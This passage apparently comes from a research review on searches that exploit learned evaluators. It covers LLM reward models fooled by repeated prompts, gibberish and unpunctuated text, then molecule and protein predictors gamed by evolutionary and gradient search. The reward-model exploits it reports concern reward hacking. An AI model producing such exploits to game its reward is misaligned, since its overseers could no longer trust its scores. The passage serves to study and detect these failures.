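| Reward model | Example of what scored highly | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | repeating the prompt | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | gibberish in the middle of a long text | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | text without punctuation | 79% | 76% | 82% |

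Llama 405B rejected only 24% of the exploits of the 70B reward model, so using it as the only judge would have made that reward model look far more robust than it was. Part of the gap may come from the scoring rule, which counted a language model's preference only if it stayed the same when the two responses swapped places. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the exploits may also fool the judges.

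The three weaknesses need different measures. Comparing perplexity with and without the prompt should reveal the copied prompts, and a sliding window should reveal the gibberish. Text without punctuation is still readable and on topic, so it is plausible by most standards, though worse than punctuated text.

Disagreement between reward models is another possible measure. In a simulated setting, where a third reward model stood in for human values, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 for the exploits but only −0.05 for ordinary responses. Disagreement can help identify extreme exploits, but it is almost useless for judging which of two ordinary responses is better. The search had rewarded disagreement directly, so disagreement is not independent evidence for these exploits.

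Retraining worked better here than it did for most image classifiers. After two rounds, each adding about 1,000 exploits as examples of bad responses, the same kind of search no longer succeeded. A different kind of search might still succeed.

*Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) also used reinforcement learning, but with encodings that did not tie the search to readable language. It targeted two Skywork reward models, one built on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama-based model had ranked first on RewardBench 2, which tests how well reward models pick the better answer. The table shows average scores over 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt (one for GPT-5), and how many responses outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt. Scores from the two reward models are on different scales.

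| Responses | Llama-based score | Beat GPT-5 | Qwen-based score | Beat GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | | 8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Exploits, first encoding | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Exploits, second encoding | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

The exploits mix repeated fragments, words from several languages and pieces of computer code. They have regularities, but no reader would take them for answers. Random tokens score badly, so the reward models don't give high scores to text just because it is strange. The second encoding before any training is an even better control, and corresponds to an unselected control for images. Against the Llama-based model it scored −18.15 on average, and about 1% of its responses beat GPT-5, so selection accounts for essentially the whole effect.

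Zhang and colleagues also truncated exploits of the first kind and rescored them. The average score stayed below GPT-5's up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to above 30 between there and the full 2,048 tokens. The shorter versions also contain repetition, so repetition alone doesn't produce the high score. The researchers conclude that the response has to be long enough, but the content of the last 256 tokens might also matter. Removing 256 tokens from the middle instead would help distinguish these explanations.

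Evidence on fluent exploits is thinner. Zhang and colleagues recount earlier findings that reward models favour overly long answers and answers that only appear correct. As a comparison, Bukharin and colleagues trained a model on each reward model's score, without looking for exploits, for three times the training time that gave the best results. People disagreed with the reward model's preference for the trained model's responses in 18% to 24% of pairs. In the simulated setting, such responses were often good, with quirks like excessive formatting.

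These percentages don't show how many responses contained errors, because the judges only picked the better of two responses. Perplexity and compressed length would probably flag few of the errors. Detecting a fluent but wrong answer takes a reader who knows the subject or has a reliable reference.

### Similarity and synthesis for molecules

For molecules, the usual distance measure starts from a fingerprint, a list of typically 1,024 or 2,048 bits that record which small groups of neighbouring atoms occur. The Tanimoto similarity of two molecules is the number of bits set in both, divided by the number set in at least one. If one molecule has 40 bits set, another has 50, and they share 30, the similarity is 30 / (40 + 50 − 30) = 0.5. A candidate's highest similarity to any training compound shows how far it is from the evaluator's training data.

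High similarity doesn't make a molecule useful. *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues, 2019) describes a deliberately trivial generator that inserts one carbon atom at a random place in a training molecule. It beat most of the trained generators on a standard measure of distance between collections of molecules, and it scored 1.000 for novelty because the novelty measure excludes only exact copies.

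Search can also produce the opposite problem, a very simple molecule that scores well. logP measures how readily a molecule dissolves in oil rather than water, and researchers often test search methods on a version that subtracts penalties for large rings and difficult synthesis. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) notes that a very long carbon chain still scores extremely well on this version, and that most of the methods it compared had only learned to repeat one pattern. Long chains can also inflate docking scores, which estimate how well a molecule fits a protein. *In Search of Beautiful Molecules* explains that a long, flexible chain adds contacts with the protein while making the molecule worse as a drug. Because the usual logP and docking scores are fixed formulas, these cases are evidence about how search behaves but not about what a neural network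 has learned.

The synthetic accessibility (SA) score estimates how easy a molecule is to make. It rewards fragments that are common in known molecules and penalises complexity. It therefore has much the same weakness as a density model, since a long carbon chain contains only common fragments.

Many genetic algorithms include the SA score in the objective, so it is no longer an independent check. *PGFS++* (2026) points out that an expert or a retrosynthesis model, which plans a route to the molecule from simpler ingredients, still has to judge whether anyone could make the result. *A Genetic Algorithm for Navigating Synthesizable Molecular Spaces* (2025) instead restricts mutation and crossover so that every candidate comes with a plausible synthesis route. This change of encoding rules out many impossible molecules before the search begins, but it doesn't make the predicted property more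 accurate.

### Control models trained on separate data

Renz and colleagues also tested whether a molecule's high score carries over to models that the search never queried. They used three drug targets, the proteins JAK2, EGFR and DRD2, and divided the known compounds for each into two halves with the same share of active ones. They then trained three random forests, collections of decision trees that vote on whether a molecule is active:

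- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search tried to raise its score.
- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

A score is the share of trees that vote "active". The first of three search methods, and the only evolutionary one, was a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules. The second was a language model for SMILES strings, repeatedly retrained on its own best outputs. The third was a particle swarm, in which many candidates move through the inputs of a trained generator and share information about good regions. All three use only the evaluator's scores.

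With every target and method, the optimisation score rose more than either control score, and the data control score sometimes stalled or fell. The molecules also became more similar to the first half of the data than to the second. Many contained groups of atoms that chemists would reject, such as nitrogen–fluorine bonds. Renz and colleagues concluded that the searches had exploited quirks of one model and its training data. They recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

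Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, replied that nobody had checked whether the models agreed before the search. They set aside 10% of each dataset, added close variants of those molecules, and trained the three models on the rest. The optimisation model and the data control already disagreed on the molecules set aside, by about 0.3 on average among those with the highest optimisation scores. For EGFR, even the highest-scoring molecules scored 0.5 to 0.6 on the optimisation model and less than 0.2 on the data control.

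They then used these molecules to predict the control score for each optimisation score. During the searches, the control scores didn't fall below the predicted range, so the original disagreement was enough to explain the gap. The datasets had only 667 to 842 molecules, with as few as 40 active ones, which makes such disagreement likely.

Part of the gap between an exploit's scores on the optimisation and control models may also appear in ordinary molecules. In an invented example, an exploit scores 0.6 on the optimisation model and 0.2 on the control. If ordinary molecules with an optimisation score of 0.6 average 0.25 on the control, only 0.05 of the 0.4 gap needs another explanation. A search can reach scores that no ordinary molecule has, and this baseline is then unavailable.

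The reply doesn't show that the high scores were right. Picking the top-scoring molecules from any collection favours those that the model overrates, and a search does the same with far more candidates. Langevin and colleagues blame the predictive models rather than the search, but either way, the optimisation score overstates the molecules' likely activity. They acknowledge that the searches may still have exploited biases.

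In a second experiment, they built two tasks on which the models agreed from the start, and the gap largely disappeared. They also started the searches from the molecules set aside, whereas Renz and colleagues had started from a random sample of a large public database. The improvement may therefore come partly from starting closer to the training data.

Even then, the SMILES language model produced some poor molecules, with repeated nitrogen-rich rings and long chains containing sulphur–sulphur bonds, although the control models scored its molecules about as highly as the optimisation model did. Agreement between models trained on separate data therefore can't replace a chemist's review.

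In *Active Learning Enables Generation of Molecules that Advance the Known Pareto Front*, Antoniuk, Li and colleagues (2025) also attribute much of the problem to predictors that generalise poorly. Retraining on new quantum-chemistry simulations of the generated molecules improved classification accuracy by 79% on molecules unlike the original data.

### Recent searches against property predictors

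*A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) tested molecular design with and without a limit on distance from the training data. It used Monte Carlo tree search, a gradient-free but non-evolutionary method that builds SMILES strings symbol by symbol and returns to promising beginnings. The objective combined each candidate drug's predicted activity against EGFR, stability in the body and ability to cross membranes.

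Without a similarity limit, the predicted properties improved while the molecules became less like the training data and known EGFR drugs. With the limit, a molecule scored zero unless its highest Tanimoto similarity to the training compounds reached 0.66 for activity, 0.55 for stability and 0.43 for membrane crossing. The search then produced molecules with the core structure typical of EGFR drugs.

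It rediscovered gefitinib, an approved drug that Yoshizawa and colleagues had removed from the predictors' training data. This is encouraging, but the generator was trained on 224,153 molecules from a public database, and gefitinib may have been among them. Similarity can also be misleading, because a small change to a molecule sometimes alters its activity drastically.

Fedorov, Nihei and Gryn’ova (2026), in *Multi-Solvent Graph Neural Network for Reduction Potential Prediction Across the Chemical Space*, used evolutionary search to look for battery molecules whose reduction potential, a measure of how readily they accept an electron, lies in a chosen range. Five networks trained on different splits of the data all had to predict a potential in that range for each molecule. Fedorov and colleagues then calculated the potential with quantum chemistry, which is a much stronger check than another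 trained model.

The average prediction error was 0.08 to 0.26 eV, about the same as on ordinary test molecules. But the researchers computed it only for molecules whose predicted and calculated potentials were both in the range. One of the ranges was 0.25 eV wide, so no molecule counted there could have had an error above 0.25 eV. The averages leave out the largest errors, which are the most likely to be exploits. The share of candidates whose calculated potential fell outside the range would be a better measure.

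*Protein Counterfactuals via Diffusion-Guided Latent Optimization* (Kłos, Bender and Kades, 2026) compared evolutionary and gradient-based search on proteins. Each method had to change a protein so that a predictor's output switched, for example from unstable to stable. The genetic algorithm and a simple hill climber changed amino acids one at a time or in combination, while gradient descent changed a list of numbers that a decoder turns into a protein.

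| Search | Stability | Fluorescence | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 55% | 36% | 17% |
| Hill climbing | 23% | 13% | 3% |
| Gradient descent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gradient descent kept near real proteins | 100% | 19% | 100% |

The table shows how often each search switched the predictor's verdict. Every success of plain gradient descent decoded to the original protein, so its apparently perfect score came from changing the predictor's input without changing a single amino acid. This can't happen with the genetic algorithm, which works on the amino acids themselves. The version in the last row uses a diffusion model to pull each step back towards real proteins, and at most 3% of its successes decoded to the original. It is therefore worth decoding an exploit and scoring the decoded version again before measuring anything else.

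Kłos and colleagues judged plausibility only by computed properties, including pLDDT, a structure predictor's confidence in the shape it predicts. Judging plausibility this way requires care when pLDDT is part of the objective, as work by Kshirsagar and colleagues shows. They used a language model that proposed changes to proteins and received the resulting scores, a method that is gradient-free but not evolutionary. The model learned to raise pLDDT with repeated motifs and long runs of the amino acid alanine, so the researchers added the 6-mer test to the feedback.

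With this and other warnings in place, the search made designs succeed 2.5 times as often, and the gain held up under a second structure predictor that the search had not used. The second predictor is a useful control, but both were probably trained on many of the same known structures, so they may share some weaknesses. Laboratory tests are needed to determine whether a designed protein folds into the intended shape.
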